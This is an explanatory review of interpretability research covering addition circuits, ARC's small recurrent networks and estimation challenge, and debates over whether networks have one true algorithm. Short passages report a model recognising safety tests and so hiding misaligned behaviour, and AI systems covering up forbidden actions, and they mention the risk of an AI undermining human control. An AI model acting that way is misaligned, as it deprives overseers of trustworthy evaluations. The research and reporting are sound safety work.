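Studying neurons and studying features seem to give similar accounts of addition. Many features in Claude respond to the same kinds of patterns as the neurons in Llama, and Ameisen and colleagues say their results broadly agree with those of Nikankin and colleagues. The main gain from studying features was finding the links between them, which turn the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described into what Ameisen and colleagues call a graph of heuristics.

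### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examine different parts of the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe the vectors that pass between layers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that read those vectors and write to them. The parts of the helix correspond roughly to the two paths in Claude.

| Part of the helix | Example of a neuron's heuristic | Example of a feature in Claude |
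|---|---|---|
| Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | The first number is even | The sum ends in 5 |
| Line and circle with period 100 | The result is between 150 and 180 | The sum is near 92 |

A single neuron can fit both a trigonometric description and a lookup table. Suppose that, for the problem a + b, a neuron sums cos(2π(a − 6)/10) and cos(2π(b − 9)/10). The total is 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and at most 1.81 for any other pair of last digits. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron is active only for that pair, so it acts as the table entry for _6 + _9. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that some of their features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark had fitted with trigonometric functions.

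Researchers still disagree about how regular the collection is. If the model rotates a helix, a few waves should predict how the relevant neurons respond to every pair of numbers. Some entries could be missing or irregular if the model has learned its table entry by entry, and a formula fitted to some pairs of digits would then fail on others. GPT-J kept 75% of its performance with fitted waves, which suggests that its collection is fairly regular. But Ameisen and colleagues found important features in Claude that waves can't describe, such as one for numbers that start with 9. The clock account probably describes part of the process well, and it fits GPT-J better than Llama.

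None of these experiments compares all three accounts in one model. GPT-J would be the obvious choice because two of the teams have already studied it. Researchers could build an attribution graph for it, then check whether the features in the last-digit path depend only on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Swapping only those circles between two problems should change the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size.

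### Whether heuristics can make up an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with algorithms, and conclude that the models use a mechanism somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation. But by the definition that Eberle and colleagues take from Turing and Knuth, a collection of heuristics is an algorithm, because it is a finite set of rules that transforms inputs into outputs. The procedure in Claude also computes intermediate values in a definite order, since it must identify the last digits of the two numbers before it can find the last digit of the sum. Even the schoolbook method relies on a memorised table for adding single digits.

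The heuristics lack the generality of the schoolbook method, which repeats the same few steps for numbers of any length. A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with results in the thousands, so a model would need more rules to cover a larger range. The heuristics also take much longer to describe, because they involve thousands of neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B.

Even a long list of rules can be the correct description of what a model does, but a useful explanation should also predict which problems the model will get wrong. For Llama, the number of heuristics that matched a problem did not predict this. Kantamneni and Tegmark did better with GPT-J by explaining why its wrong answers were usually off by ten, but they could not predict which sums it would get wrong.

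## Tiny recurrent networks and the standard of full explanation

None of the accounts of addition in language models let us calculate how many sums a model will get wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, thinks a full explanation of a network should let us calculate this kind of number. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers for researchers to try to explain to that standard. The networks do simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC tried and failed to fully explain the next one it studied closely, which has 432.

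### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that report the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 5, 4, the answer is the third position. A network with *d* hidden units reads a list of *n* numbers one at a time. Its hidden state *h* starts at zero, and the network updates it with each number *x*:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ)

After the last number, the network computes C hₙ, which gives a score for each position, and chooses the position with the highest score. Here b contains *d* weights, A contains *d*² and C contains *nd*.

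| Hidden units | Length of list | Parameters (d + d² + nd) | Accuracy on random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it. After the network reads the first number, x₀, its two units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After it reads the second, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first unit favours the first position, and the second unit favours the second. With 3 and 5, the units end at 2 and 0, so the network chooses the first position, which holds the smaller number.

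The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less regular. Because ReLU is made of two straight pieces, the inputs divide into regions, six in all. Within each region, the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. The same three cases occur when the first number is positive and when it is negative.

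| Second number compared with the first | Units active at the end | The network's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Well above | First only | First position, always correct |
| Close | Both | Second position if a₀x₀ is larger than a₁x₁, otherwise the first |
| Well below | Second only | Second position, always correct |

The network can therefore make mistakes only when the two numbers are close, and only because a₀ and a₁ differ there by about 1 part in 2,048. If we plot each pair of inputs as a point on a plane, the mistakes lie in two thin wedges between the line x₀ = x₁ and the network's dividing line. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the centre equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle. That is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

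### An explanation as an estimate

That calculation is what ARC calls an explanation, a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss that follows from the network's structure and not from trying out examples. ARC mostly uses accuracy in place of loss, since the two are closely related. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, before any analysis, we could guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time.

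ARC grades an estimate partly by comparing its squared error with what sampling achieves using the same amount of computing, where sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes. For the smallest network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as precise as one from tens of thousands of samples. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. An estimate only has to be close on average, without the guarantee given by the accuracy proofs for networks that combine shuffles.

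ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the coincidences an explanation relies on. A check that could have gone either way adds one bit, and a match to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits (2,048 = 2¹¹). Any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy after the explanation adds more bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights, so that training can account for every coincidence.

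ARC's checks on the smallest network total 40 bits: 14 for the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four, 4 for comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four outer regions, and 22 for finding them nearly equal in the two middle regions. The four outer comparisons seem to follow from the sizes ARC had already checked, so 36 bits may be enough. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the work training did, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal in the middle regions. But ARC gives no measurement of that work, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood is partly a judgement.

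### Where the understanding stops

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a much deeper network, the checks would require far more bits than the weights contain and would be too slow to match the efficiency of sampling. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC could build an improved version of the network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

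In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for units with a recognisable function. The values of units 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, starting from zero. At each step, unit 2 takes the previous sum of the two units, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. On the list 3, 5, 4, the units hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0. Because the sum can take any value, the methods that extract automata by sorting hidden states into a few groups would be little help.

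Three more units use this pair. Unit 7 holds the difference between the largest number so far and the latest number. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the number before the latest one out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the number before that. These features help find the second-largest number, because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

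The hand-built network needs 22 units, however, and the trained one has only 16. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in its own design. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, with errors that matter more in the more complicated units. ARC could say what some of the parts do but couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well.

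Sampling is hard to beat on this network. By a simple calculation, running the network on 10,000 random lists would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and this takes only about 30 million multiplications. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on average over copies of the network with noise added to the weights, because a single estimate could be close by luck.

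Readers soon made some progress. One found that four units closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived (R² = 0.992). Another, Keane, found that the network was always right when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Removing almost any unit badly reduced accuracy. The network also seemed to work differently depending on which of the two largest numbers came first.

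Keane then used the fact that a ReLU is linear once we know whether it is active. If we know which units are active at each step, the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. Three directions explained 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number came first, and one direction explained 87–93% when it came second. This makes the network look much simpler, but a full estimate would also have to derive from the weights which patterns occur and how often. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimate that meets ARC's challenge, with or without AI help.

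### Good estimates without a readable algorithm

It seems possible to make a good estimate without having found a network's algorithm, so meeting ARC's definition wouldn't show that we have found it. ARC itself describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

The difficulty is partly that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to avoid the word in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always improves quickly enough for the corresponding sum to stay finite. This property is purely formal, so one could search for estimators that have it without defining "mechanistic". They found such estimators for several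 problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, which ARC verified in the proof checker Lean.

The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle. But beating random sampling would still be an imperfect substitute for "mechanistic". Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread the test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often do it too. They use only the network's outputs, so they can produce a better estimate without explaining how the network works.

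A contest provided more examples. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to estimate a network's average output from its weights, within a fixed computing budget. The networks were MLPs with random weights, at first with eight hidden layers of 256 units. ARC eventually wanted to handle trained networks, but thought it best to start with random weights and then adapt the methods to each step of training. Its existing methods beat sampling on wide networks but broke down as depth grew. In the last phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the networks had 16 layers of 1,024 units, and the budget was about 2.2 trillion operations, enough to run one of these networks on very roughly 100,000 inputs.

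An estimate of this kind can start from the distribution of the inputs. In the first layer, each unit adds up normally distributed numbers, so the total is also normal. If the total's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, its average after ReLU is about 0.40. The estimator calculates this average for each unit, along with how the units vary together, and uses the results to estimate the next layer. From the second layer on, the totals are no longer exactly normal, so errors build up. This procedure doesn't identify an algorithm for a task, and a random network hasn't learned a task.

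Some entries were even further from a readable explanation. In the warm-up round, the best ones appeared to feed calculations of this kind into another trained network, which produced the final estimate. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that takes 75% of its answer from a calculation on the weights and 25% from sampling. This combination lowered the baseline error by about 25%, and it works if the two parts tend to make different mistakes. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) mentions a participant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

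The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to have expected this, because it offered separate prizes for algorithmic contributions and awarded them at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* discourage heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models. The score alone couldn't distinguish these from a method that improves understanding.

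So a good estimate is not enough to show that we know a network's algorithm. The standard is more convincing as a way to expose gaps in an explanation. Trying to calculate how often the 432-parameter network is wrong exposes gaps in the running-maximum explanation, even though that explanation can easily feel complete.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help with directly. Neel Nanda, who had led the analysis of the clock algorithm, is a member of the team. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, but it was unclear what a slightly lower error meant for understanding a model. The researchers learned more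 by testing whether the features made classifiers work better on unfamiliar data, and found that for the most part they didn't. They now want each project to have a measurable task on which success would count as progress towards making advanced AI safe.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know the model's algorithm to discover that the original result was unreliable. The 8% is harder to interpret, though, because the altered model is not quite the one people use.

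Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted. The team still does basic research on how models think, but at several levels of abstraction.

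*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a focus on measurable tasks can crowd out understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but researchers compare the results with those of methods that skip it. Projects survive if they do better in this comparison, whether or not they explain anything. The paper also warns that tools which describe a model's activations in words may report thoughts the model never had.

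ARC argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to understand them fully should first be able to explain a model with a few hundred parameters that does the same. This is a reasonable test of the ambitious programme, but the results so far support the pragmatists. They also give reason to be less optimistic than Cammarata, who thinks that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, because knowing what individual units do was not enough to fully explain a network with 16 of them.

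ARC also has practical aims, such as finding out whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Sampling may never produce that situation, and a highly intelligent system might recognise an artificial version of it. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that full reverse engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a theory that works on tiny or random networks will lead to one that works on large trained models soon enough to be useful.

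AI could shorten that route. Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on their failed conjecture. They now consider this a mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure, so that more capable systems will have well-posed problems to work on.

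## Whether a network has one true program

ARC judges an explanation by the estimates it yields, so two very different explanations of a network could both meet its standard. Most people who look for a network's algorithm expect to find only one. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends partly on when two descriptions of a procedure count as the same algorithm.

### When two algorithms are the same

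The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Textbooks usually present a version of Euclid's algorithm that divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version kept subtracting the smaller number from the larger. It turns 48 and 18 into 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6.

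Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm" (*When are two algorithms the same?*, 2008). Mathematicians call both the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method "Euclid's algorithm", even though the subtraction version takes more steps and a child who hasn't learned division can use it. They also use the name for a version that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. That version goes straight from 48 and 18 to 6, because 48 is 6 away from 54, and never produces the remainder 12.

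Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can also depend on what somebody wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program produces a long string and another program reads it. We could store the whole string and pass it on, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it. Storing the string is faster but needs much more memory. Someone programming a small device would call these different algorithms, while someone with a large computer might consider the difference an implementation detail.

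Even one person with one purpose can have trouble deciding whether two programs use the same algorithm. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks an item as a pivot and separates the smaller items from the larger ones. A common refinement uses the median of three items as the pivot. Using five or seven items instead hardly makes a new algorithm. But if we keep adding items until the pivot is the median of the whole list, finding it is nearly as hard as sorting the list, and few people would still call the result quicksort.

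Neural networks have a similar problem because their weights are continuous. For example, one network might compute parity with a running tally, while another of the same shape works in pairs. If we gradually changed the first network's weights to match the second's, the activations would change smoothly, with no obvious point at which one program ended and the other began.

*On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) disputes that these examples are decisive. It argues that people are bound to disagree without a precise definition, so their disagreement is a weak reason to stop looking for one. It proposes a definition for simple programs, but can't prove that the definition matches the intuitive idea. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky describes one extreme where every program is a separate algorithm and another where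 all programs that compute the same function are one algorithm. Yanofsky considers the choice between them subjective.

One example from Blass and colleagues is especially relevant to networks. A Turing machine is a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If it writes numbers as rows of strokes, it naturally divides by repeated subtraction, so the two versions of Euclid's algorithm become the same machine program. Someone who knew every step of this machine still couldn't tell which version it was running.

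The ambiguity here is harmless because both descriptions are true, and the division version only leaves out some of the steps in the subtraction version. The tally and pairing programs for parity conflict, however, because they imply different results if we change an intermediate value. A network can easily have several true descriptions that differ in detail, so the serious question is whether it can have two that conflict.

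### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Cognitive scientists faced a related problem when they used computer programs as models of the mind. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains that Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two standards for such models about four decades ago. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which is all the Turing test checks. It is strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm and the same functional architecture. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* describes the functional architecture as the set of primitive operations from which a system builds its algorithms.

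Pylyshyn argued in *Computation and cognition* that rules acting on symbols correctly describe the behaviour of both people and computers. If thinking is literally computation of this kind, a model that gets the right answers through the wrong steps is a wrong theory of thinking.

Knowing the architecture would settle some disputes about whether two programs are the same algorithm. On a machine that divides in a single step, the two versions of Euclid's algorithm are clearly different. But researchers need evidence that a step is primitive, and in a neural network the primitive step could be, for example, one neuron's weighted sum or the work of a whole layer. Multiplying two cosines is one step in the clock algorithm for modular addition, but a layer of ReLU neurons has to build the product from many smaller operations.

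Pylyshyn's standard is also too strict for many comparisons. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* renames it "hard equivalence", because a transformer and a brain can be alike in the ways that matter despite their different architectures. The paper proposes a looser standard that still requires more than matching answers. Researchers need a similar standard to compare two networks of different sizes.

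### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva offer such a standard in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require anyone to say what the interpretations are:

1. Find the parts of each network that don't matter for the behaviour, and alter them. This produces variants that should still work in the same way.
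2. Check whether the first network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the second network. Two sets of activations are alike if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with new variants.

If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be the closer one about half the time. The score, called congruity, is then 1. It falls to 0.5 if the network's own variant is closer three-quarters of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

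Sun and Toneva checked this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform, and turned each program into a transformer. Every program decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, in ascending or descending order, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They then produced 100 variants of each network.

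Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. An intermediate score for the sorting programs seems right. Blass and colleagues think one could reasonably call sorting upwards and sorting downwards either one algorithm or two.

The method also gave sensible results for language models completing the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

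However, Sun and Toneva needed the published circuits for these language models to know which parts they could safely alter. Their test also compares activations through linear maps, so two networks that ran the same algorithm but stored its variables in different non-linear codes could look unrelated. Sun and Toneva accept that equivalence depends on which maps from networks to interpretations are allowed. If every map were allowed, nearly any network would count as an implementation of any interpretation, by a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved.

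### The view that there is one algorithm to find

Realists think that a network's causal structure determines its algorithm, whether or not anyone has found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this view explicitly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", made up of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough. It must also describe real parts of the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and be open to refutation.

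The best argument for realism is that something inside the network must account for its success on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed that an image network that learns to classify real photographs can also memorise random labels, but then it is useless on new photographs. The architecture and training method are the same in both cases, so the difference must be in what the network has learned, which realists want to identify.

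Some researchers go further and suspect that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, a search for short programs that explain the data. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner of this kind in the 1960s. It gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can express, but no computer could run it. Researchers who think deep learning resembles this ideal point to the modular-addition networks, which replaced a memorised table with a compact method. They also point out that separately trained networks often develop activations that a simple linear map can convert into one another. If training is such a search, there is good reason to expect an algorithm inside the trained network.

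This is still only a hypothesis. Nobody has precisely defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights, or explained how training could find short programs efficiently. Similar activations are weaker evidence than they seem, because networks may represent the same facts about the world but use them differently.

Networks built from known programs give realists their clearest examples. Sun and Toneva's sorting networks sort in an obvious sense, and the congruity test could distinguish them from the networks that count. But we know the right answer because Sun and Toneva wrote the programs, whereas a trained network has no author whose intentions could settle the question.

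The main objection to realism is that incompatible algorithms can fit the same network, as they did in the XOR experiments. Realists can reply that some of those algorithms fit only because the tests were too weak or the maps too flexible. They can also say that a network with two redundant pathways runs two procedures, so the true account includes both. When researchers find no algorithm, realists can argue that one may still exist. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running old video games, and the methods didn't reveal how the chip worked, even though it was running programs.

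Requiring an explanation to be faithful raises a different problem. The only explanation that matches every activation exactly is the network itself, so anything shorter has to leave something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that what to leave out depends on the researcher's aims, and quote a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." This is compatible with a modest realism, in which the network determines the right explanation once someone has chosen the precision, though that choice has to come from outside the network.

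### Explanations chosen for a purpose

Pragmatists think researchers should look for useful explanations of a network, not its one true algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends this position and treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler system used to answer chosen questions about the network. A probe and a circuit are surrogates for different questions, so researchers don't need to ask which is the real explanation. A good surrogate lets people predict and control the network, and still works when they intervene on the network.

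Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, support this approach with examples from other sciences. One biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real.

They apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, which find more or fewer features in a model depending on the settings researchers choose. Researchers often treat this as a fault because they assume the model has one correct set of features. If it doesn't, a coarse set may be better for controlling the model's outputs and a finer set for detecting deception.

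The biological example is less of a problem for realists than Williams and colleagues suggest. A neuron fires and its ion channels open, and both descriptions are true at once, just as both versions of Euclid's algorithm can be true of one Turing machine. To refute realism, pragmatists need cases in which two conflicting descriptions are equally good.

Realists can also object that a useful explanation may not stay useful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses activations that accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. An earlier concept in the network might cause both the activations and the refusal. In that case, editing the activations wouldn't change whether the model refuses, and the predictions could fail on new kinds of prompt. Pragmatists can reply that an explanation based on these activations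 is bad by their standards too, because it doesn't help anyone control the model.

Joshi and colleagues take a position between the two. They think evidence can identify a class of explanations that nobody can yet tell apart, but not a single true one. Two iron filings may look and weigh the same even if one is magnetised, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, a new kind of experiment on a network can separate explanations that had seemed equally good. A realist could accept all this and still hold that one filing was magnetised before anyone tested it.

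### Letting generalisation decide

Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguish whether a network implements an algorithm from whether that algorithm explains what the network does. They deliberately set a low standard for implementation. A network implements an algorithm if some reversible redescription of the network, however strange, has that algorithm as a causal abstraction.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend this permissive standard by arguing that it gives us full control over the algorithm's variables and lets us change one without disturbing the others. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we wanted to understand only one fixed behaviour of one network.

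But we almost always want to use a small sample of what a system does to predict how it will behave elsewhere, including after more training. The task is usually open-ended too. An algorithm explains a network's behaviour well if it helps predict these further cases, and most of the strange redescriptions won't.

This criterion can favour an algorithm that fits the network less well. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality wrongly treats one pair of different objects as a match. An algorithm with this exception written into it would fit the network perfectly, while the standard algorithm would mispredict how the network treats that pair. But the standard algorithm lets us say that the network has made a mistake by representing two different objects as the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the standard algorithm, which is simpler, may also be a better guide to new cases.

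One objection is that some algorithms, such as the tally and pairing programs, give the same answers in all new cases. If a network followed one of them perfectly, the way it generalised couldn't show which one it was using. But real networks make errors, and these can help to tell algorithms apart, as they did for Li and colleagues' permutation models. The algorithm a network uses might also affect what it learns most easily next.

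The criterion works less well when two explanations make equally good predictions about everything we can test. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't claim that it will always leave only one explanation.

### Networks that may have no short program

Sceptics doubt that a trained network must have an algorithm a person could write down and follow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Rudin (2019), Páez (2019), and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) as critics who question whether the search for one true algorithm is feasible.

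The strongest reason for doubt is that training rewards correct outputs, whether or not the method is readable. A network could generalise by exploiting thousands of small but real regularities, with no short rule that covers them all. Llama's addition heuristics look somewhat like this, and so do the 11 units that ARC couldn't explain in its 432-parameter network. Even a short description might not help, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, compressing a file doesn't make it easier to understand.

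A network might also use concepts that people can't learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They call the opposite view the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing for either form, and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true.

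Ayonrinde and Jaburi do suggest how someone might try to prove the principle. Any universal Turing machine can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can similarly explain any other mind of comparable complexity, given enough time and the right tools. But this comparison isn't enough to support the principle, because a person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea why it gave its answer. The principle requires explanations short enough to grasp, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how to measure an explanation's complexity.

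Some evidence supports optimism. As Joshi and colleagues mention, Schut and colleagues (2023) helped chess grandmasters improve by teaching them concepts taken from a chess-playing network, which suggests that people can understand concepts that are new even to experts. The sceptics' evidence is largely failed attempts to find a program, and the microprocessor study shows that researchers can fail even when there is one to find. General scepticism is too strong, because the networks that learned modular addition do have compact methods. It is still uncertain how much of a large language model works the same way.

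### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed about every experiment. For example, the small circuit *M\** solves hierarchical equality in one step. Geiger, Harding and Icard can calculate how it responds to any change, and nobody disputes the results. People disagree only about whether to say that the circuit "implements" the two-step algorithm. Using one word for the permissive relation and another for the strict one would resolve that disagreement.

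Other questions about maps have factual answers that don't depend on what "implement" means. For example, does a map fitted on familiar inputs still work on unfamiliar ones, and do language models ever store variables in non-linear codes?

Simplicity raises both kinds of question. A pragmatist may prefer a simple explanation because it is easier to use, and that preference needs no evidence from networks. A realist who believes in program synthesis makes the factual claim that training tends to produce simple algorithms. If so, a simple algorithm is more likely to be the one a network uses. One could test this by collecting pairs of algorithms that fit trained networks equally well on familiar inputs, then checking whether the simpler one better predicts the networks' mistakes on new inputs. Networks compiled from known programs wouldn't help, because their algorithms didn't come from training.

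Such a test would need to measure the simplicity of the algorithm and the map together, because someone can make an algorithm look simple by moving the difficult work into the map. The test would also have to weigh simplicity against other explanatory virtues, such as precision and the range of cases covered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat what makes one mechanistic explanation better than another as a central problem for future work.

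How much an explanation has to cover depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to correct a single kind of error may only need an explanation of one fixed behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether a model will stay safe after further training needs an explanation that covers inputs and changes nobody has tried. Once the purpose is clear, whether a particular explanation serves it is a factual question that realists and pragmatists should be able to agree on.

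If two conflicting algorithms both passed the tests, a realist would still expect some further experiment to separate them, while a pragmatist would see no need for one. So far, researchers have found conflicting algorithms that fit the same network mainly in small networks or with very flexible maps. Nobody knows whether two could pass every practical test on a large trained model.
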